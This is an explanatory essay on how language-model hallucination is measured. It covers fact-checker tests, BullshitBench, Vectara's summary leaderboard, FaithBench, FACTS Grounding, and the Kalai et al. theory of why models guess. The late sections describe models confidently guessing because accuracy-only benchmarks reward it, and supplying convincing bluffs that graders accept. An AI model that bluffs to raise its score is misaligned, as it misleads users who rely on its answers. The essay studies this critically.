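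Some of the reference answers also depend on the date, such as those on when the most recent pandemic occurred and whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. Turner found 19 such questions among his 256 and judged that the answers to about 15 could plausibly change. Other answers were open to dispute from the start. An outside checker disagreed with the reference answers on 7 of 100 questions, though Lin and colleagues suspected that the checker was wrong on some of them. A model that scores 97% may therefore differ from one that scores 94% only in agreeing more often with the people who wrote the test.

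TruthfulQA's more basic limitation is that its set of myths is fixed. The true answer to its question about cracking your knuckles, for example, comes from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, so any model trained on Wikipedia has probably seen the correction, perhaps many times. The benchmark can show whether a model prefers a well-known correction to a well-known myth, but not how it handles a falsehood that nobody has corrected yet.

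### False claims that are still spreading

Fact-checkers are well placed to test this because they handle false claims while the claims are new. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images, miscaptioned videos and false statements circulating online. It asked before publishing its fact checks and, in some cases, again afterward. In August 2026 it reported 39 major errors over five months.

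Many of the errors concerned where an image or video came from. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models misidentified an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok and ChatGPT gave Tel Aviv as the location of a video of a fire in Glasgow. Chatbots can also misidentify real footage as AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this with footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which was real but had a false caption.

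Errors sometimes persisted after corrections were published. After Full Fact wrote about the Artemis image, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still classified it as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro also repeated its mistake about the market fire.

These results show that the errors happen but not how often, because Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked. AI companies also objected that it had used developer interfaces instead of the ordinary apps, included older models, and supplied links to images instead of the images themselves. Those choices could well have made the chatbots look worse than they do in normal use, particularly on questions about images.

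*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a smaller test from the same summer that does give a rate, and a more favorable one. NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put all 30 to six popular chatbots with web access.

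On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted a reply as a debunking only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all sound, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

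A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots spread false claims in 35% of their answers on controversial news topics, up from 18% the year before. The better NPR figures don't establish that chatbots improved, because the claims, chatbots and grading were different.

Tests like these, unlike TruthfulQA, measure how models respond to false claims too recent to be in their pretraining data. If a model repeats last week's hoax, the error is usually not an imitative falsehood in the original sense. The model may have misread a picture or guessed, or a search may have returned the false story. It also can't rely on a correction learned in pretraining. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training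 data. If so, models would tend to do well on old myths and worse on new ones, even if their general tendency to accept claims in their input stayed the same.

In October 2026 the charity Full Fact published a different kind of test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers for factuality, timeliness, consistency, transparency about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

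The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their typical mistakes were more mundane and perhaps more likely to affect someone's life. Some gave an old figure or policy as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying to all four nations. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that gave a coherent answer and later abandoned it.

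Repeating the questions daily reveals such changes. If a chatbot answers a question correctly six days a week, a test that asks it once has a six-in-seven chance of missing the error. TruthfulQA's main procedure compares one answer per question with a fixed list, so it can't detect answers that change from day to day, and it may penalize an answer that is more up to date than the list. But the October results come from only 22 questions, most of which were not about hoaxes in circulation, so they don't contradict the errors that Full Fact reported in August.

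### Questions that make no sense

A user can also lead a model into error with a question that has no sensible answer. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, measures whether models object to such questions. Its second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms plausibly but have no coherent meaning. A question in this style might ask how far a bank should raise the viscosity of its loan agreements before an audit.

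Three models grade each reply green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it notes a problem but still answers as if the question made sense, and red if it accepts the nonsense. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, reports that the share of green replies across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. The best results for OpenAI and Google were 48% each, from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%.

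A model that confidently answers a question about the viscosity of loan agreements has failed to detect that the question is faulty. The answer isn't an imitative falsehood, because there is no popular belief on the subject to imitate, and a larger training set couldn't supply a missing fact, because there isn't one. TruthfulQA includes some loaded questions, such as why you shouldn't sit close to the television, but they rest on familiar beliefs, and the model's training data may include people correcting them.

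The scores partly reflect a model's style of reply as well as its ability to detect nonsense. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique of the method, argues that the test rewards blunt refusal. A model that spots the problem, mentions it politely and then tries to guess what the user meant could get an amber grade. GPT-5.4's score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that it accepted the nonsense in the other 52% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three graders, might also favor replies in its own style, although averaging the three grades limits the effect. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why scores range from 2% to 91%.

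Larger models tend to do better, but size explains only some of the range in scores. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion weights, rejected 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, rejected 78%. Anthropic's scores rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Arena concludes that developers can train models to challenge nonsense. That seems likely, although Arena doesn't identify the training that made the difference.

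Extra reasoning often helps models recall stored facts, but it did not reliably help on BullshitBench. Several model families rejected fewer questions when they reasoned at length. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question should be answered.

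## Tests of whether a summary matches its source

A model summarizing a document doesn't have to recall facts, because they are in the prompt. Tests of summaries therefore measure factual consistency, or agreement with the source. On the best-known test, some of the most capable models do worse than much smaller ones, although these errors look like the easiest kind to eliminate. Even specialists often disagree about which sentences are errors.

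### From source to score

The tester gives a model a source text and asks for a summary that uses only that text. A grader, usually another model, scores how well the summary matches the source. The tester then reports the share of summaries that score below a cut-off.

Early graders were classifiers that judged whether one text implies another. FactCC, from 2019, was trained on artificial errors that its developers created by changing details such as names and numbers in sentences from the source. SummaC compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the document and combines the results (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*).

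Vectara, a company that sells AI search and agent software, uses a classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) to score each summary between 0 and 1. It counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard is the share of summaries counted this way, excluding articles that the tested model declined to summarize.

A guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks shows what such a grader has to catch. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 summarize the guide in pieces and then combine them. The guide recommends a length of 2–3 inches for cooking and allows longer pieces for eating raw. The summary included these claims:

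| Claim in the summary | What the guide supports |
|---|---|
| Stack the slices and cut them into sticks | Supported |
| Make the sticks about 1/8 to 1/16 inch thick | Supported |
| Make them 2–3 inches long | Supported only for cooking |

A grader that checks each claim separately could flag the third claim. HHEM, as Vectara uses it, gives the whole summary a single score. If the score were 0.7, the summary would pass and the mistake would not appear in the hallucination rate. If it were 0.4, the summary would count as hallucinated, just as it would if every claim were false.

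Scoring the whole text at once can hide errors. In a test on summaries with deliberately generated hallucinations, *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that HHEM caught 32% of the hallucinated summaries and passed 79% of the clean ones. Adding a step that looked up evidence for individual details raised the share of hallucinated summaries caught to 54%, but it lowered the share of clean summaries passed to 69% and added eight hours of computing to a ten-minute job.

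### Vectara's original and harder leaderboards

The original leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. By August 2025 it barely distinguished the best models. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* for that month lists 27 models with hallucination rates of 2% or less. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 1.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model from the early days of ChatGPT, had 1.9%. Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model summarized, so the two models differed by about four summaries.

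In late 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of about 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. They cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a passage from a chip manual on how a device starts up. The new prompt limits the summary to 20% of the source's length. It also forbids the model to use its own knowledge and includes the instruction "Do not infer."

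Rates rose, but very unevenly:

| Model | Original articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

Snapshots of the new leaderboard put GPT-5 at 15.1%. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, summarized the same articles with hardly any increase, so harder articles can't be the whole explanation. The new articles must have exposed a difference between the models, either in how they write or in how HHEM grades them.

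The pattern seems to have continued into 2026, although the evidence again comes from snapshots and is therefore a little less secure. The October snapshots gave error rates of 8.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 3.1% for the small GPT-5.4 nano. Argon rarely guesses on closed-book questions, so a model can apparently learn to admit that it lacks a fact and still add claims that are not in the document it is summarizing.

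### Whether reasoning makes summaries worse

Vectara pointed out that several "thinking" models had rates above 10% on the new articles. Perhaps a model that reasons before it writes draws conclusions that the source doesn't state and includes them in the summary. The original leaderboard allows a partial test of this, because it lists some models at more than one reasoning setting and gives the average length of their summaries.

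| Less reasoning | More reasoning | Change in hallucination rate | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | 4.9% to 1.4% | 84 to 96 words |
| o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | 6.8% to 5.1% | 82 to 79 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, thinking | 4.4% to 4.5% | 98 to 100 words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% to 14.3% | 88 to 77 words |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.0% to 7.7% | 79 to 139 words |

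Only the original DeepSeek pair, R1 and V3, fits the idea that reasoning makes summaries less faithful to their source. R1's high error rate attracted a lot of attention, but the two models also had different training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The next versions of the two models had nearly equal rates. When the same model reasoned more, its rate fell or stayed about the same. The test documents are short news stories, though, and reasoning might do more harm on long or technical ones.

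Yuan and Zhang tested a wider range of texts, including dialogues, scientific papers and chapters of novels, with 100 documents from each of eight collections. GPT-5's summaries were the most consistent with their sources on two automatic measures, and human raters scored them the most faithful of the five systems they compared, at 4.42 out of 5. So a reasoning model can summarize more faithfully than one that doesn't reason. But when Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on three of the collections, its consistency scores fell, while its similarity to human-written summaries barely changed. They suggest that the model "over-thinks" the source and fills gaps that aren't there.

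They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on scientific papers with no reasoning and with reasoning budgets of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Of the two consistency measures, AlignScore was lowest at the largest budget (0.75, against 0.88 with no reasoning), while SummaC was highest there (0.53, against 0.48). Both measures were applied to the same summaries, so at least part of the apparent effect of reasoning depends on which measure is used.

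Summary length is another possible cause. The grader accepts or rejects each summary as a whole, so a longer one has more chances to fail. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims would have a 4.9% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims would have a 14% chance. Length clearly wasn't decisive on the original articles. R1's summaries were shorter than V3's, and R1-0528's were 60 words longer than its counterpart's but had no higher hallucination rate. Length could matter more on the new articles, where a summary limited to 20% of a very long document can still run to thousands of words. Measuring the error rate per claim would help settle this.

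Small models have some of the lowest rates on the new articles, but probably not because they are small. On the original leaderboard, GPT-5 at high reasoning did better than GPT-5 mini (3.2%), which did better than GPT-5 nano (4.7%). Among the Qwen3 models, rates ranged only from 2.2% to 4.4%, even though the largest had more than 50 times as many weights as the smallest.

I would look instead at how closely a model follows the source's wording.

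Yuan and Zhang found that prompting methods that led to more paraphrasing also tended to produce less consistent summaries. A model that copies sentences can hardly contradict them, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied the article would get a perfect score. If small models copy more, that would explain their low hallucination rates even if they aren't better summarizers. Nobody seems to have tested this on Vectara's new articles.

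### What human annotators found

Vectara's researchers have also compared graders like HHEM with human judges. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, assessed 750 summaries by ten models of the same 75 passages from the original leaderboard. The researchers chose passages whose summaries the automatic detectors had disagreed about, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

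The annotators could label a passage of a summary in three ways. "Unwanted" meant it contradicted the source or added something neither supported nor true. "Benign" meant the source didn't support it but general knowledge or logic did, so a reader might welcome it. "Questionable" meant people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination. Each summary took the worst label it had received.

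| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels | Original leaderboard, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 55% | 68% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 79% | 85% | 2.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models on unwanted hallucinations but came seventh when benign ones counted too. Its summaries often contained additions that a reader might accept, so its rank depends on whether the test counts them. HHEM gave Qwen2.5 7B a lower hallucination rate than Llama 3.1 70B, but people found unwanted hallucinations in far more of Qwen's summaries. The human figures cover only difficult passages, so they don't prove that the leaderboard ranked the two models in the wrong order overall, but they make its ranking hard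 to trust.

Bao and colleagues judged the leaderboard's ranking and the annotators' ranking to be broadly similar. Tamber and colleagues, using all three labels, later found that the leaderboard reversed the annotators' order for 16 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models. A random ranking would reverse about 22.

The automatic detectors did badly on individual summaries. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check separate claims, reached 62%, and Vectara's commercial HHEM reached 55%. When most detectors made a mistake, they usually passed a summary with an unwanted hallucination.

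Choosing test passages on which detectors disagreed makes all detectors look worse, especially those used to choose the passages, which included an open version of HHEM. Tamber and colleagues give a fairer picture by averaging results across four collections of summaries, one of them FaithBench. The open version of HHEM averaged 66% when it graded whole summaries, and the best method, a prompted GPT-4o, averaged 77%, so both still gave many wrong verdicts.

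The FaithJudge method shows the grading model how people annotated other summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grading model, its accuracy on FaithBench averaged 84% across the summaries people had labeled unwanted and those labeled consistent. It missed 74 of the 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. People must first annotate several summaries of every article, so the method is hard to extend to thousands of new documents.

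Asking a strong model for a general quality score is not a good substitute for these tests. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, a GPT-based judge scored all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness, while human raters gave them 3.98 to 4.42.

### Gray cases

Human judgment also has limits. When the FaithBench annotators worked alone, their agreement in some batches was no better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement reached 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it was lower when the gray labels were included. Tamber and colleagues counted 151 of the 750 summaries, about one in five, with a gray label as their final verdict.

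True additions, like the Merck detail in the Ebola vaccine example, are the simplest gray case. A general reader may welcome them, but a lawyer who needs a record of what the article contains would have to remove them. FaithJudge is inconsistent about them. It flagged 34 of the 84 summaries that people had labeled benign and passed the other 50.

Inferences are harder to judge because they range from arithmetic to speculation. Suppose an article says that a shop opened in 1990 and closed ten years later. A summary that says the shop closed in 2000 makes an inference, which Vectara's new prompt forbids, but few readers would object. If an article reports a scandal and the director's resignation a day later, a summary that attributes the resignation to the scandal may well be right, but the article doesn't establish it. A strict test would reject both summaries, and a lenient one might pass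 both.

Summaries can also lose qualifications. In the vegetable guide, Yuan and Zhang treated the missing condition about cooking as an error, yet the human-written reference summary also told readers to cut chunks 2–3 inches long without giving the condition. A summary has to leave things out, and how much harm a dropped condition does depends on the text. The omission is harmless in the vegetable guide, but dropping "for adults only" from a dosage is a serious mistake, even if every word in the summary comes from the source.

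A summary can also fail by omitting a whole point. Another of Yuan and Zhang's systems left out the final cutting step, which made the instructions useless. A test that only checks for unsupported claims wouldn't penalize that omission.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding is designed to prevent models from scoring well by saying very little. Each prompt contains a document and a request, such as to summarize it or answer a question about it. Judge models first disqualify replies that don't adequately address the request, including vague or evasive ones, and then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining replies. The original version used three judge models from different companies to limit the effect of a judge favoring its own output.

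A revised version with better judges is one of four parts of the FACTS suite. The other parts test answers about images, closed-book recall and the use of a search tool. The overall score is the average of the four. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores from late 2025, where higher is better:

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
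| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 52.0 |

Better factual recall evidently doesn't make a model's output more faithful to a source document. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall but somewhat lower on grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5 on grounding despite much weaker recall. The scores also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning causes poor grounding. GPT-5 and o3 both reason before answering, yet they scored 33 points apart, with GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, in between.

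The results can't be converted into Vectara's hallucination rates. GPT-5's score of 69.6 doesn't mean that it made unsupported claims in 30.4% of its replies, because some of the failures may be inadequate answers. The two tests also use different documents, requests and judges.

### Errors with the answer in the prompt

A model with the source in its prompt doesn't have to recall facts, but it still has to select and reword them, and either step can change the meaning. It can also add information from its training, and nothing in the output distinguishes that from what was in the document. A single error can be enough for a long summary to fail. Vectara also replaced its original articles with harder ones once models had nearly mastered them, much as Artificial Analysis did with its closed-book questions.

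Some of the measured error comes from the grader, and a simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *h* be the true share of hallucinated summaries, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of clean summaries that it wrongly flags. Then:

- Reported rate = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose that a leaderboard lists a model's hallucination rate as 10% and that the grader catches half of the hallucinated summaries. If the grader also wrongly flags 10% of clean summaries, the true rate may be zero. If it wrongly flags only 2%, the true rate is about 17%.

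In Vectara's own results, HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of those summaries were wrongly flagged. If HHEM were equally reliable on every model's writing, false alarms would explain only a few points of GPT-5's 15.1%, and the rest would be real departures from the source. But HHEM may well be less reliable on summaries that paraphrase heavily or cover long technical documents. Missed errors lower the measured rate, and the FaithBench results suggest that they are more common than false alarms on difficult passages.

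The gap between 3% and 15% is therefore probably too large to be only a grading artifact, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 8.7% and Claude Opus 5.5's 9.9% could easily be one. HHEM's single score doesn't show how many of the flagged summaries would mislead a reader. To find out, people would have to read a sample and separate the harmful errors from the benign additions, as the FaithBench annotators did for an older generation of models.

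## Why training and scoring produce confident guesses

Many models guess on closed-book questions even when the instructions tell them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, who posted their explanation in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, trace this to two stages of training. Pretraining leads a model to invent facts it has not seen, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Later training could correct this, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, and guessing raises accuracy. The paper supports its claim about pretraining with a theorem. Its claim about scoring is more open to doubt because it relies on simple arithmetic and a review of popular benchmarks.

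### From checking statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which looks easier than writing one. They show that any language model can be used as a checker for this task, and that if the checker makes many mistakes, the model must also make many errors when it writes.

The argument needs a few definitions:

- V is the set of valid texts, and |V| is the number of them. "I don't know" counts as valid.
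- E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |E| is the number of them.
- The source is the body of text that the training data come from. It contains no errors, and each valid text has some probability of occurring in it.
- The model's error rate is the total probability that it writes a text from E.

The model can serve as a checker that labels a text valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Half of the test examples are valid texts, drawn with the same relative frequencies as in the source, and half are errors, all equally likely. The misclassification rate is the share of examples that the checker labels wrongly.

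Each error that the checker accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The checker accepts it because the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The checker can also reject valid texts. Suppose the texts it rejects have a total probability of *r* in the source, so they make up *r*/2 of the test. A model that matches its source will also give these texts a total probability of about *r*. Let δ be the size of any mismatch. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each rejected text no more than 1/|E|. At least *r* − |V|/|E| − δ must therefore go to errors.

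Adding the two results gives:

- Error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

For example, suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of 100 people and gives every date the same probability for every person. There are 36,500 possible statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the checker rejects them all. It misclassifies every valid statement but no errors, which makes the misclassification rate 50%. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 36,400/36,500, which is also 99.73%.

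The theorem allows for a model that never errs, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that only recites its training texts. Both models write some texts far more often than they occur in the source, which makes δ large enough to cancel the rest of the bound.

Pretraining, however, pushes δ toward zero. If a model gives 70% of its probability to texts above the threshold, but those texts make up only 60% of the source, further training would tend to lower their probabilities because that would improve the model's predictions. OpenAI's preprint of the argument includes evidence from GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore explains how a model comes to make errors during pretraining, but it doesn't require a released chatbot to keep making them.

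### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the inequality, we need to know how often the checker fails. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could infer from other facts. If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the date might as well have been drawn at random after training ended, so no checker can do better than a coin toss on it.

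An estimate that Alan Turing devised shows how much is likely to be missing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. Their singleton rate is the share of training examples stating a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. For a training set of *N* examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

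- Error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this formula, |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. The table shows the bound for a singleton rate of 20%.

| Term | *N* = 100 million | *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
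| 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sample-size term | 1.5% | 90.3% |
| Minimum error rate, if δ is zero | 18.0% | None |

With 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated pretrained model must get at least 18% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler rule in their main text, that the error rate is at least the singleton rate, which produces a similar figure. They also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen andguesses at random among the possible answers for the rest. Its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the 18% bound can't be far below the lowest achievable rate.

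With 10,000 examples, the bound is useless, because it would guarantee an error rate of only about 9% even if every fact appeared only once. At a singleton rate of 20%, it rises above zero only with roughly 330,000 examples or more. The bound is this weak because of its large sample-size term. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, that term starts as 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*, where γ is the permitted chance of failure, and setting γ to 1% gives the 35 after rounding up. Pretraining data are so vast that the term probably matters little for large models, but it matters for small experiments.

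The theorem extends an earlier one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover prompts or abstentions. The earlier theorem has a much smaller sample-size term, about 6% at 10,000 examples, so it can apply to small models.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the older theorem on simple models that choose each item in a statement based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' output that was false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have produced more false statements, but these models became less well calibrated as more of the training statements appeared only once, which lowers the theorem's minimum rate of false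 statements.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without changing the singleton rate. Fine-tuned language models showed the same link between singletons and false statements. The experiments support the theory's main prediction, that a model can make fewer errors if it stops matching its source. But they used short, tidy statements, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to a chatbot.

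### Capitals, references and letters

Country capitals appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get them wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that there is also no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule.

Invented references are harder to explain. The title of a book or article usually appears many times, for example in other works' references, on the author's website and in library catalogs. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem doesn't establish this, but it seems plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models often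 fail to recall facts they have stored.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple case in which a poor model must make errors however much data it is trained on. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts the next word from only "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

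Modern models also have limits that cause errors. In ten trials described in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word has only one. Models read tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters harder. More training examples might not have helped V3 much, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted correctly by spelling the word out.

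### What a guess is worth

Pretraining produces a model that guesses, and developers then work hard to change how it behaves. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists partly because most tests reward it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the test measures accuracy, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and an abstention scores zero. Under the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model should abstain.

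The same calculation works for any penalty. Let *c* be the chance that the answer is correct and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is *c* − *L*(1 − *c*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if:

- *c* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
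| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

OpenAI's preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

When wrong answers aren't penalized, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best strategy on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being correct.

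Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how misleading accuracy can be:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered about 61 more than GPT-5-mini but got only about five more right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still prefer o4-mini. Judging by accuracy alone can also make a remedy for guessing look like a step backward. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated penalties, one check made Gemini 3 Pro abstain when two of its answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention the scoring, this check lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%.

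No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong guess about an acronym is usually harmless, but a wrong figure for an elevator's weight limit could kill someone. A penalty also can't make a model good at judging how likely it is to be right. If a model is right 30% of the time but its confidence is 80%, it will still guess when the penalty is set to discourage answers below 75% confidence.

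### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used in four prominent leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports how well calibrated models are, but its main score is accuracy.

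The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may score lower than making something up. Model graders in general also sometimes accept a long, wrong answer as correct, which rewards a convincing bluff.

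Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them in mid-2025. One of the leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year. Newer rankings such as Artificial Analysis's overall index give some weight to abstention. But the review is good evidence that the best-known tests at the time rewarded guessing.

The evidence that the tests caused the guessing is weaker. Kalai and colleagues didn't train similar models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers also face much the same benchmarks, yet on AA-Omniscience Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less often than Claude Fable 5.2 when it lacks the answer. The benchmarks may encourage guessing in general, but they can't explain such a large difference between two companies' models. The companies must have trained their models differently or given abstention different weight.

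Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It can replace many guesses with correct answers, but when it finds nothing useful, a test that measures accuracy still rewards guessing.

### When memory is limited

Kalai and colleagues' singleton bound concerns facts that a model has never seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every fact but lacks the memory to store them all exactly. They assume a limited list of facts with no pattern to them, scattered among a vast number of plausible claims, and they count any claim not on the list as false. The model gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a perfect model would give 1 to everything on the list and 0 to everything else.

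To see why limited memory leads to errors, imagine a model that stores a short code for each fact instead of the fact itself. It will recognize every fact it stored this way, but it will also accept any false claim with a matching code. Longer codes produce fewer false matches but take up more memory. Programmers have used a similar method since 1970 in Bloom filters, compact data structures for checking whether an item is on a list.

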